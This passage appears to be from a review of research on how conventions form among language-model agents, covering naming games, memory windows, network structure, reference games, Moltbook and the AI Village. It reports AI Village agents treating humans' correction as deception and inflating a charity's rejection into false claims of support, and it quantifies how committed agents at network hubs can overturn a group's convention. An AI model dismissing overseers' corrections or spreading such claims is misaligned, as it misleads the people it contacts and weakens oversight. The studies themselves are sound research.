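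In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the same game with newer open-weight models and found a similar problem. At first, all the agents saw the ten names in the same order, and they agreed largely because they shared a preference among the names. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name instead of the first on the list. With seven of the models, groups still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and with an eighth they no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so list order does not explain their result.

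### How a group acquires a preference

When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they had no clear preference at the start, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Ashery and colleagues use the term collective bias for cases where a group favours one convention although its members show no preference when tested alone. They traced it to how the model responds to particular memories. The table gives the chance that an agent with a memory of two interactions copies its latest partner.

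| The two interactions | Latest partner chose M | Latest partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then failure | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Success, then failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failure, then success | 100% | 99.6% |
| Success, then success | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A model with no bias between the letters would have the same figure in both columns. Nearly four-fifths of the total difference comes from the first row. In that row the agent has seen each letter once from its partners and has failed with both, so its memory gives it little reason to choose either, and a slight bias towards M determines its choice. Averaged over all eight memories, the chance of choosing M is 56 per cent. From then on, agents are more likely to succeed with M than with Q, and each success leads them to choose M again.

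The strength of the bias varied by model. Llama 3 also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 settled on its favoured letter in 36. Claude groups split 26 to 14. If both letters were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve.

### Overturning a settled name

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group holds a convention. They started groups in complete agreement on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always choose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

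| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M by themselves. In Llama 2 groups, the agents opposing the favoured letter had to make up two-thirds of the group to overturn it.

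The models are not strictly comparable, because Llama 3 agents had a window of three interactions and the others had five, a difference that could matter a great deal. Suppose each ordinary agent copies whichever letter most of its remembered partners chose, and a quarter of the group is committed to M while everyone else still uses Q. M will have a majority in an agent's window 16 per cent of the time if the window holds three interactions, 10 per cent if it holds five and less than 2 per cent if it holds 15. A longer memory should therefore protect a settled convention against a minority, whether or not the convention is a good one. Ashery and colleagues did not report testing this by varying the window length for a single model.

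### Sixteen agents on eight networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied the memory window (the last 2, 5 or 10 interactions) and restricted which agents could meet. Each group had 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which chose from ten letters and gave no reasoning. The study used eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Each round, the program picked a random pair of neighbours to play. A run lasted 1,600 rounds, so each agent played about 200 times. There were 18 runs for each combination of network and window, or 432 in all.

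In the four networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, any agent can reach any other in a few steps and an agent's neighbours are seldom neighbours of each other. In the four they call centralised, agents form tight clusters with few links between them. The term "centralised" is slightly misleading, because every agent has the same number of neighbours.

| Window | Final success, decentralised | Final success, centralised | Rounds to settle, decentralised | Rounds to settle, centralised |
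|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.942 | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.906 | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.891 | 615 | 190 |

Final success, the share of pairings that matched in the last 50 rounds, fell as the window grew, especially in decentralised networks. Longer windows also left more rival letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more of them overall.

A clustered network can have a high success rate even when its agents are split between two conventions. Suppose 16 agents form two clusters of eight, and only two of the network's 24 links run between the clusters. If one cluster uses Q and the other uses M, 22 of the 24 links still connect agents that match, so the success rate is 92 per cent. If the same 16 agents were paired at random, they would match less than half the time.

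A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays within half a letter of its final level. A group can therefore settle quickly without agreeing on one letter. With a window of 10, centralised networks settled about three times as fast as decentralised ones, but with several rival letters still in use. With a window of 2, decentralised networks settled faster, usually on a single letter.

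The likely reason is how agents behave at the border between two local conventions. An agent with a window of 2 can see at most two of its three neighbours, so on the border between a Q cluster and an M cluster it keeps changing its letter. The border moves until one letter takes over or the runs end. An agent with a window of 10 sees each neighbour about three times on average and keeps to the local majority, so the border stays in place.

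In decentralised networks, fewer agents are sheltered in this way, and a long window mostly makes agents slow to change. An agent that remembers ten partners, all of whom chose Q, needs six meetings with M users before M is in the majority. With a window of two, it needs only two. Earlier simulations in which forgetting helped showed a similar effect.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that memory has opposite effects on settling time in centralised and decentralised networks, and that this holds under looser definitions of settling. The evidence is much better for centralised networks. When a run counts as settled once it stays within one letter of its final level, instead of half a letter, centralised networks take 424, 93 and 70 rounds to settle as the window grows. Decentralised networks take 303, 210 and 322 rounds, so the middle window is fastest and the shortest and longest are almost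 equal. The fall in final success is firmer evidence that long windows hurt agreement in these networks.

### Predicting the partner

To find out how the agents chose, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their choices with two standard rules. In fictitious play, an agent assumes that its next partner will choose each letter as often as its remembered partners did, and picks the letter with the best expected score. Let *b*(*i*) be the share of remembered partners who chose letter *i*. A match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, so the value of *i* is:

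*U*(*i*) = 100*b*(*i*) − 50[1 − *b*(*i*)]

In reward learning, the value of a letter is the average number of points the agent has earned by choosing it, or zero if the agent has not tried it. Suppose an agent chose X and then D, with two different partners who both chose R. Under fictitious play, R is worth 100 and every other letter is worth −50, so the agent chooses R. Under reward learning, X and D are worth −50 and the other eight letters, including R, are tied at zero, so the agent has no reason to pick R over a letter nobody has used.

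Mehdizadeh and Hilbert converted each rule's values into probabilities and checked how much probability the rule had given to the letters the agents chose. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at every window length. Its advantage was greatest with a window of 2, when agents remember trying at most two letters. Once an agent keeps succeeding with one letter, the two rules predict the same choice.

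Ashery and colleagues' figures are also evidence against reward learning. An agent that succeeds with Q and then fails with it has earned an average of 25 points from Q, compared with zero for the untried M. Reward learning therefore predicts that the agent will choose Q again, but Llama 3.1 switched to M 94 per cent of the time. Fictitious play predicts no preference, since partners chose each letter once. The model gave more weight to its latest partner, which neither rule allows for.

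The instructions in the prompt may explain part of the fit. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which is close to a description of fictitious play.

They also gave 240 of the agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o mini 94 per cent. This suggests that the rule is not specific to Gemini, but it does not show that groups of the other models would end up in the same state. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, a small difference in how one model read ambiguous memories was enough to determine which letter the group adopted.

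### Agents between clusters

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents that bridged clusters did worst. They measured bridging by betweenness, which is high for an agent that lies on many of the shortest paths between other agents. An agent whose betweenness was 0.1 higher than that of others in the same network matched its partners about 5 percentage points less often with a window of 2, and about 7 points less often with a window of 5 or 10. The pattern held in all eight networks.

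A bridge, an agent on the border between two clusters, can match at most two-thirds of the time if two of its neighbours use Q and one uses M, while agents deep inside either cluster can match every time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert think long memories make matching harder for bridges by preserving more of the conflicting evidence. Long memories also leave more rival letters in the whole group, so there are more borders where bridges can occur. Their analysis does not separate these two explanations.

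A bridge could match everyone if it used Q with some neighbours and M with others. But the program did not tell agents which neighbour they were playing, so even an agent with a perfect memory could not have done this.

### Larger groups

Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this expense by simulating agents from a table of the models' choice probabilities. With two words to choose from, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have only 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 different memories. They gave a model each memory in turn and recorded its probability of choosing each word. Simulated agents then drew their choices from this table without calling the model again. The simulations closely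 matched smaller runs with the models themselves.

Flint and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference individual agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. The direction of the effect was hard to predict from how agents behaved individually. All four models had nearly the same initial tendency for "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

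Larger groups were more predictable. For each model and pair of words, all groups above a certain size that agreed chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Group size could also change which word was favoured. An individual Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

In a small group, chance can give the less favoured word, Q, an early lead. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with a probability of 56 per cent. Among 24 agents, more will choose Q than M about one time in five, and Q may then take over, but among 1,000 agents Q will almost never be ahead. Flint and colleagues' mathematical analysis of very large groups leaves out chance, and its predictions match the large simulations.

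Two of Llama's word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", did not fit this pattern. Small groups agreed, but large ones stayed permanently mixed.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that above the threshold the result is no longer a norm, because a norm must be one of several outcomes that similar groups could reach. Lewis's definition of convention is less strict on this point, since it requires that another regularity could also have solved the problem. In some of Flint and colleagues' cases, the losing word would have been stable if a group had started with it, so the group has a convention in Lewis's sense even though the model's leanings made the outcome certain. A group of Llama 3.1 agents that cannot stay on Q even when they all start there is different, because M has no stable alternative for those agents.

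Opinions seem to follow a similar pattern in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents were drawn to the majority view in groups of 20 to 500. This pull stayed about the same or grew slightly as group size increased, while the effect of the models' own bias tended to shrink.

### Sparse networks and hubs

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents with the same extracted probabilities on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The memory window was always five interactions. In some networks every agent had four neighbours, while in others a few hubs had many more neighbours than the rest.

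For three of the four models, groups agreed fastest when anyone could meet anyone, and slowest when each agent had only four neighbours. In the most extreme case, agreement with four neighbours took 12 times as long as when anyone could meet anyone. With 16 neighbours, groups of the same model never took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama groups did not follow this pattern and agreed faster on sparse networks for some word pairs.

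Fixed neighbours usually slowed agreement. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's partners before each interaction, the agents agreed a median of 14 per cent sooner, and 45 per cent sooner in the ten slowest cases. This fits Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's finding that local agreements can delay a global one.

But fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. With "young" and "old", groups of 1,000 or more Llama agents never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the partners, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. With "more" and "less", only a tenth of the groups of 1,000 with fixed neighbours agreed, and none of the larger groups did.

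Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention in a group of 10,000. The table gives the median over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

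An attacker who controls the hubs thus needs about a sixth as many agents as one who controls randomly chosen agents. However, results varied widely around the medians. Some Llama conventions collapsed with no committed agents, and a few others changed only when every agent was committed.

The favoured word was also often easier to displace in sparse networks. To displace it, randomly placed Phi agents had to make up a median of 29 per cent of the group when any agent could meet any other, but only 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the share was higher in the sparse network, at 31 per cent compared with 24 per cent.

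Hubs reached a given success rate slightly sooner than other agents. They have many neighbours and therefore play much more often. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's bridges, however, did worse than their neighbours. A bridge has the same number of neighbours as other agents, but its neighbours disagree.

This also means that a window of fixed length covers much more time for some agents than for others. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected agents have about 55 neighbours on average and play nearly 13 times in each population round, while the least-connected have about four and play about once. A window of five interactions therefore covers less than half a round for a hub and about five rounds for a poorly connected agent. If old evidence slows agents down, the same window could make hubs too forgetful and poorly connected agents too slow to change. Passaro and colleagues did not vary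 the window, so they could not test this.

### A simulation in which longer memory helped

An earlier simulation seems to contradict Mehdizadeh and Hilbert. In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine agents using GPT-3.5 had to survive on limited food and land. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or donate. A robbed agent could resist or concede, and if it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior in return for protection. A group had settled when one agent ruled all the others, directly or through a chain of superiors.

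Agents normally remembered their last 30 actions. Dai and colleagues also tried 20, 10 and a single day. Across 83 runs, groups with longer memory tended to settle faster (correlation −0.38). With one day of memory, groups took more than 90 days on average to unite, compared with about 21 in the baseline.

The correlation is modest, since memory length accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in settling time. It may also depend on very few runs. Dai and colleagues generally ran three simulations for each changed setting, so only about nine of the 83 would have had a memory other than 30 actions. The result is stronger evidence that having almost no memory is harmful than that a memory of 30 actions is better than one of 10.

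The results could differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a group as settled when it stopped changing, even if it still used several letters, while Dai and colleagues required complete agreement. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the decentralised groups with short windows nearly always reached a single letter, and longer windows gave them no advantage.

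The task probably matters more. In the naming game, agents can change their letter at any time, so an agent's memory of an old interaction may be out of date. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, an agent cannot take back a concession, and when its superior submits to someone else, the agent automatically comes under the new ruler too. The group can therefore only move towards unity, so there is no outdated convention for a long memory to preserve.

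The prompt also told agents to concede only if they were absolutely sure that they would rarely win a fight. An agent needs a record of several defeats to be that sure, and one day of memory seldom provides it. Dai and colleagues suggest that longer memories help agents recognise the advantage of conceding. However, a string of losses is often bad luck, because with the strengths used in the study, the stronger of two agents would typically win only slightly more than half of their fights. A long memory might simply give an agent enough losses to make it give up, whether or not its opponent is stronger.

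In another test, Dai and colleagues erased an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate. Groups then took 36 days to unite instead of 21. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's simulations, erasing an agent's memory after it switched options had helped, but those agents could switch back if the new option failed.

Letting agents withdraw their concessions would test this explanation. If longer memory still led to faster unity, the permanence of the concessions could not be the reason.

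### A longer window is not a notebook

These experiments vary how many raw interactions an agent sees. They do not compare agents with and without notebooks, so they do not show that notebooks would split a group into rival camps.

An agent that writes "always use Q" in a notebook and treats it as an instruction may keep using Q longer than an agent that sees only its last ten interactions, because new interactions do not displace the note. In a clustered network, a few such notes could keep the borders between conventions from moving.

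But a notebook could also do what a longer window did not, since an agent might use it to record that M was gaining ground or that the whole group would benefit from one letter. If the program identified a bridge's partners, the bridge could note which letter each neighbour used. It would then match all of them, but this would leave it no reason to change and might let the rival conventions persist.

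The right window length also depends on how much the agents have to remember. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents needed only one letter, and a window of 2 was enough. Talebirad and colleagues' pairs needed messages for eight objects, and with 25 messages they did better as the window grew to 20 rounds. A group that had to agree on a whole code might need long records for the code and short ones for judging what others currently do.

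An experimenter could isolate the notebook's effect by giving every group the same window, adding notebooks to half of the groups and counting the conventions that survive. The method that made groups of 100,000 possible would not work here, because it depends on listing everything an agent's memory could contain. A window of five interactions has 1,365 possible contents with two words and about ten billion with ten words, and a free-text notebook has far too many to list. The experimenter would have to run the models directly, probably in much smaller groups.

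## Comparisons with people, and agents on open platforms

People who keep referring to the same things soon develop short names for them. Psychologists study this with the repeated reference game, in which one player describes a picture, the other picks it out of a set, and the same pictures come up several times. The pictures are often tangrams, which are abstract shapes with no standard names. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a player who first describes a target as "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur". Once the partner has found it, "the dinosaur" is enough the next time. For another pair, "the crocodile" might work just as well, so these names are conventions in Lewis's sense. Psychologists call them conceptual pacts when they belong to one pair.

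Ordinary words already mean something, unlike the strings of letters in the signalling game, so two players can succeed in the first round without any convention if the description is long enough. The sign of a convention is that the messages get shorter and the partner still understands them.

### GPT-5 with a complete record

Wang and colleagues ran 45 pairs of agents using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, and compared them with existing games played by 42 human pairs. In each round, both players saw a board of 20 pieces, but only the describer knew which one was the target. A correct guess earned a point and the players swapped roles. A wrong guess lost two points and the round continued. GPT-5 cannot click on a piece, so each piece had a two-letter tag, which the describer was not allowed to reveal. The agents kept every message and board from earlier rounds, so a notebook would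 not have preserved any more information.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds per pair | 78 | 20 |
| Rounds that succeeded | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per successful round | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Describer's words, first time a piece was the target | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Describer's words, second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |

People shortened their descriptions by nearly half the second time, while GPT-5 shortened its own by less than 4 per cent. The GPT-5 pairs needed few turns because the first message usually contained everything the guesser needed. A human pair would say "the batman", while GPT-5 described a "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

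The GPT-5 pairs also got worse, failing in 3.7 per cent of their first 20 rounds and 8.2 per cent of later ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the failures come late, when players should be drawing most on their shared history. But the program ended a session as soon as a describer revealed the target's tag, and every session ended this way. There were 45 sessions and 45 failed rounds, so the failed rounds are almost certainly the ones in which the describer revealed the tag. Those rounds averaged 6.6 turns, which suggests that many of the guessers were already struggling. The agents may have failed to build on a growing record, or they may have become more likely to break a rule as the record got longer.

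Two people who describe the same shape will share some words even if they have never met. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair that had the same target at about the same point in the game. Both contributors had described the shape before, but not to each other. If shared wording comes from shared history, it should largely disappear in these re-paired rounds.

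When people were paired, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used. Such expressions were rare in artificial pairs made by re-pairing the rounds. With GPT-5 agents, 97.9 per cent of turns in the real pairs contained a shared expression, compared with 98.2 per cent in the artificial pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agents share a vocabulary for shapes and do not form names with a particular partner.

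The control is a good idea, but this version cannot fully support that conclusion. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as the human ones, so nearly all of them would contain some shared expression even if the partners had not agreed on names. The gap between real and artificial human pairs is probably too large, because the real pairs had 78 rounds in which to share an expression and the artificial pairs had about ten. The word counts have neither problem, so they are better evidence that GPT-5 had the history and made little use of it.

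The agents had little reason to be brief, since writing long messages took them no effort. The human players were not told to be brief either, but talking takes effort. Each piece was also the target less than twice on average in a GPT-5 session, compared with about four times in a human session, so the agents had less chance to settle on a name. Wang and colleagues did not ask the agents to keep a list of names, with lines such as "the orange piece = the dinosaur". A list might have helped, since notebooks sometimes helped in the signalling game even when the window already held the relevant rounds.

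### Training models to use the record

Another remedy is to change the model. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used a reference game with words in place of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects without naming it, and each object came up six times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models failed to become more efficient, and their messages often got longer. Prompts that asked for shorter messages or gave examples did not work well.

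Hua and colleagues then trained the two open models on passages from television scripts in which a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. The training rewarded the short version for later mentions. It also rewarded the long version for first mentions, so that the models would not become terse with a partner who had no history to draw on. The models also learned to write a special marker before anything they had already mentioned.

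In the reference game, which was not part of the training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26 per cent over the six repetitions, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14 per cent. The listener, GPT-4o mini, also became more accurate as the games went on. Human speakers' messages shrank to 17 characters, but this figure leaves out about a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions and who Hua and colleagues thought had misread the instructions. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues also found in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) that some human speakers stay wordy and inconsistent, so people do not always form conventions in these games either.

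Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker model through simulated games with a listener model, using no human conversations. For each target, the speaker produced four descriptions, and the training favoured the shortest one that let the listener find the target. If the listener finds it from "the dinosaur with the long tail" and from "dinosaur", but not from "the animal" or "the pointy one", the training favours "dinosaur" over the other three. The listener may need the long description early in a game, but a short one will do once it has seen earlier rounds, so the speaker learns to shorten its messages as the history builds up. The training never directly rewards the speaker for repeating its own words.

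Over games with human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter and its success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. People also responded 52 per cent faster by the fourth time a photograph came up. This was partly because they had less to read and the pictures were more familiar, but on the last repetition they responded faster to this model than to versions that had not learned to be brief.

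Rewarding both success and brevity mattered. A model rewarded only for success wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer over a game. When training rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

A trained speaker still needs memory, because it has to read the earlier rounds in its prompt to know what it called each picture. Vaduguru and colleagues note that their games fit into the prompt and that longer tasks might not. In a task too long for the prompt, an agent would need both the habit of reusing names and a place to store them.

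It is also unclear how much the trained models' names depend on the partner. Wang and colleagues say that earlier work lacked a control like their re-paired rounds. A model might shorten "the dinosaur with the long tail" to "dinosaur" the same way for every partner. Showing a game's last messages to a new listener would help settle this, because a name that depends on shared history should confuse someone who lacks it.

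### Written advice and the record of play

*Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2003) reports the closest human equivalent of comparing a raw window with a notebook. Their 2000 working paper, which has almost the same title, describes the experiment in detail. Two players each chose option 1 or option 2. If both chose 1, the first player earned 150 and the second 50. If both chose 2, the payoffs were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither earned anything. Each pair played once, and then a new pair took over. Players also received half of what their successors earned, which gave them a reason to help their successors.

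In the main version, new players could read the full record of earlier choices. Each also received a message from the previous player in the same role, which recommended an option and could explain why. Opponents knew that both sides had a message but could not read each other's. The messages were much like a private notebook passed from one call of a language model to the next.

After 52 generations, Schotter and Sopher started two more chains from that point, removing most of the record in one and the advice in the other.

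| What players received | Generations | How often the pair matched |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and advice | 81 | 58% |
| Advice and the previous pair's choices | 80 | Little different |
| Full record only | 66 | Less than a third |

The advice helped even though nearly everything its writers knew was also in the record their readers could see. A player can simply follow a recommendation, but a long record of mixed results, as Goyal and Janssen argued, does not show what to do next. Advice may also have made players more willing to give way. In the main version, both players held out for their own preferred outcome in 27 of the 34 mismatches, and 33 of those 54 players then told their successors to give way.

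Players followed the advice about 70 per cent of the time. Schotter and Sopher had also asked them what they expected their opponent to do, so they could work out which option each player should have preferred. When the advice recommended the other option, players still followed it in 32 of 62 cases. Written instructions can evidently influence people more than the information behind them justifies. The advice did not have to be elaborate. More than a third of the free-text explanations accompanying the recommended options were blank or irrelevant, including "May the force be with you".

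The conventions were fragile even with advice. Pairs settled on option 2 for most of the first 25 generations, including nine in a row, and then abandoned it for about 40. A match rate of 58 per cent is also not far above what two people would get by tossing coins. Players did badly with the record alone, which is more striking.

There was only one chain of each kind, so a few unusual players could have affected everyone after them. The new chains also began during a period when pairs in the main version were mostly failing to match, so players who had only the record inherited a confusing one. A clear history of matches might have helped them much more.

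### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents write the posts, comment on them and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first two weeks to see whether the agents were becoming more like one another.

The average content of the posts soon stopped changing from day to day, while individual posts stayed very different from one another. A stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because the average would hardly move if thousands of agents each kept writing about their own subjects without reading one another's posts.

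Li and colleagues' tests of individual agents are more informative because they include a baseline. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents also moved no more towards the kind of post that had earned them upvotes than they did in a version of the data with shuffled scores. The group of most influential agents kept changing. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

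Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable influence and consensus on Moltbook to "the absence of shared social memory". This may be right, but all the agents were on the same site under the same conditions, so there was no group with a shared memory to compare them with. Other explanations also fit. The site was less than two weeks old, and the agents may have followed fixed instructions from their owners or seldom looked at older posts. Moltbook also had a good deal of memory. According to Li and colleagues' own comparison of platforms, its agents had individual memory, and its public posts are a kind of shared store. The agents may have had a usable record and not used it, like GPT-5 in the tangram game.

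An experimenter could test the explanation by giving randomly chosen communities a regularly updated summary of their customs and well-known members, and leaving the others as they were. If only the communities with summaries developed lasting conventions, memory would be the likely cause. A third group would need a summary of equal length about something else, in case any extra text in the prompt changes how agents behave.

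In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same site for a month and did find signs of shared norms. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. In 130 of the communities, at least one group did. The most common pattern was a fixed format for posts that create or trade a token called mbc-20. Posts in this format made up 57 per cent of all posts, with more than 356,000 on 9 February alone.

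The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues looked mainly for agreement across the whole site, while Feng and colleagues looked within communities. Li and colleagues' data also ended on 8 February, the day before the flood of token posts, and they had removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. This is a sensible spam filter, but it could also remove evidence of a successful convention.

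It is harder to say whether the patterns are conventions that the agents formed themselves. Posts about the same subject will resemble one another even without a convention. A trading format has to be exact for software to read it, so agents may have copied it from instructions rather than from each other. Feng and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ning Li that traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to humans.

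Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token format in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were objections to it. These objections suggest that the agents expected others to behave differently, which is part of Lewis's definition. But language models are trained on many human complaints about spam, so they could produce such objections without having learned any norm on Moltbook.

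Most exchanges on the site were also too short for much negotiation. About two-thirds of posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments, and only 0.5 per cent of conversations included a reply to a reply.

### The AI Village

The AI Village shows in more detail what agents write down and what happens to it later. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, runs it as a long-term project in which agents using different models pursue common goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, each prompt contains basic instructions, the agent's own memory text and recent events. After about 40 actions, the agent adds to its memory and starts a new session. If the memory text has become too long, the agent rewrites it.

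One convention appeared in May 2026, when the organisers asked the agents to spend a day improving their memories. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the agents settled on a common format for a file listing what each had stored, so that others could find it. One agent then built a scanner that located at least 118 items in ten collections. Another format would have worked as well, so this one fits the definition of a convention, but it formed through chat and shared files rather than private notes. The account is an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. It covers only one day, so it does not show whether the format lasted.

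On the same day, Claude Opus 4.7 sent duplicate feedback even though it had a note telling it to check whether it had already sent a message. It explained the mistake by saying that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then turned the rule into a script to block duplicate messages.

Shared records can also go unused. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents wrote onboarding guides but did not direct newcomers to them, and they wrote up lessons that they later had to learn again. They could search the Village's history, but it did not become part of how they worked. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world where written records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and changed them.

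When agents do rely on their records, they can carry false beliefs forward. Agents in the Village once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. They took their logs of searching for and discussing the document as evidence that it existed. Another agent, writing a history of the Village, later praised them for trusting their "collective experience over official pronouncements".

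In another case, the agents voted Claude Code out of a game after a technical fault. An administrator confirmed that the fault was real, but one agent still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone reading only that note would not have known that the fault was real.

Agents can also confuse their own past with another's. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude models in the Village that had trouble telling one another apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about being new to the Village when it was not, apparently copying an introduction by Claude Opus 4.5. A record that says only "Claude" may not identify which model had the experience.

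The best-documented false belief concerned a tool the agents had built to help people find out which benefits they could claim. They offered it to charities, and Heifer International politely declined by email. The agents treated this rejection as evidence that Heifer found the tool useful. Kozobarich reports that they saved this claim in memory as something to include in all future outreach. They exaggerated it from one message to the next, until agents were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

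AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that Claude Opus's notes contained both the claim of support and the rejection, and that every prompt the agent received included both. The agent could therefore have corrected the error without further information, by noticing that the two notes contradicted each other. AI Digest found no stated intention to lie in the Claude models' reasoning. These incidents do not show how often stored errors spread, because the project had no comparison group and observers naturally pick out the strangest incidents.

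## Harms measured when memory goes unchecked

Unlike the incidents in the AI Village, controlled experiments can measure the harm a bad record does, by giving agents the same task with a good record, a bad one or none. Nearly all of these experiments test one agent at a time. A single agent's record usually describes facts, users or tools, whereas a note about a convention describes what another agent will do, so the results apply to conventions only if agents treat both kinds of note alike. A partner can also affect the harm, because its reactions can expose a bad note, or it can make things worse by changing its own notes in response.

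### Entries that go out of date

A note that is correct when an agent writes it can become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple programs that each chose tools for 160 tasks. Partway through, the tool that had worked stopped working without warning, and a different one became correct. The programs differed only in how they stored past experience. The table gives the share of tasks they completed during this reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

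| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files and tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Keeps every entry | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Keeps only the latest success | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clears everything after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Withdraws entries that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 | 0.950 |

A program that kept everything did worse than one with no memory. Keeping only the latest success was no better. The tool that had worked before now failed every time, so the program saved nothing new and kept reading the old entry and choosing the same tool. Talebirad and colleagues' shared table also recorded only successful rounds. If a sender gave an old message a new meaning, the table would keep showing the old meaning until a round with the new one happened to succeed.

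Fixed rules, not a language model, made the choices behind these figures, so that random variation in a model's output would not affect the comparison. A language model might have noticed several failures in a row and tried something else. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58 per cent right with a memory that kept every version of a fact and 89 per cent with one that kept only the latest. Old entries evidently mislead a language model too, but the test had no condition without memory, so it does not show that keeping them is worse than having no memory.

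Zhou and colleagues also state that memory does more harm than good if *ξη* > *b*, where *ξ* is the chance that an old entry reaches the agent's prompt, *η* is the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* is the gain from entries that are still correct. In the signalling game with 25 messages, notebooks raised accuracy by 12 points. If the message for one of the eight objects went out of date and always failed, accuracy would fall by an eighth, or about 11 points, nearly all of that gain. Feedback after each round should limit the damage if the agents act on it.

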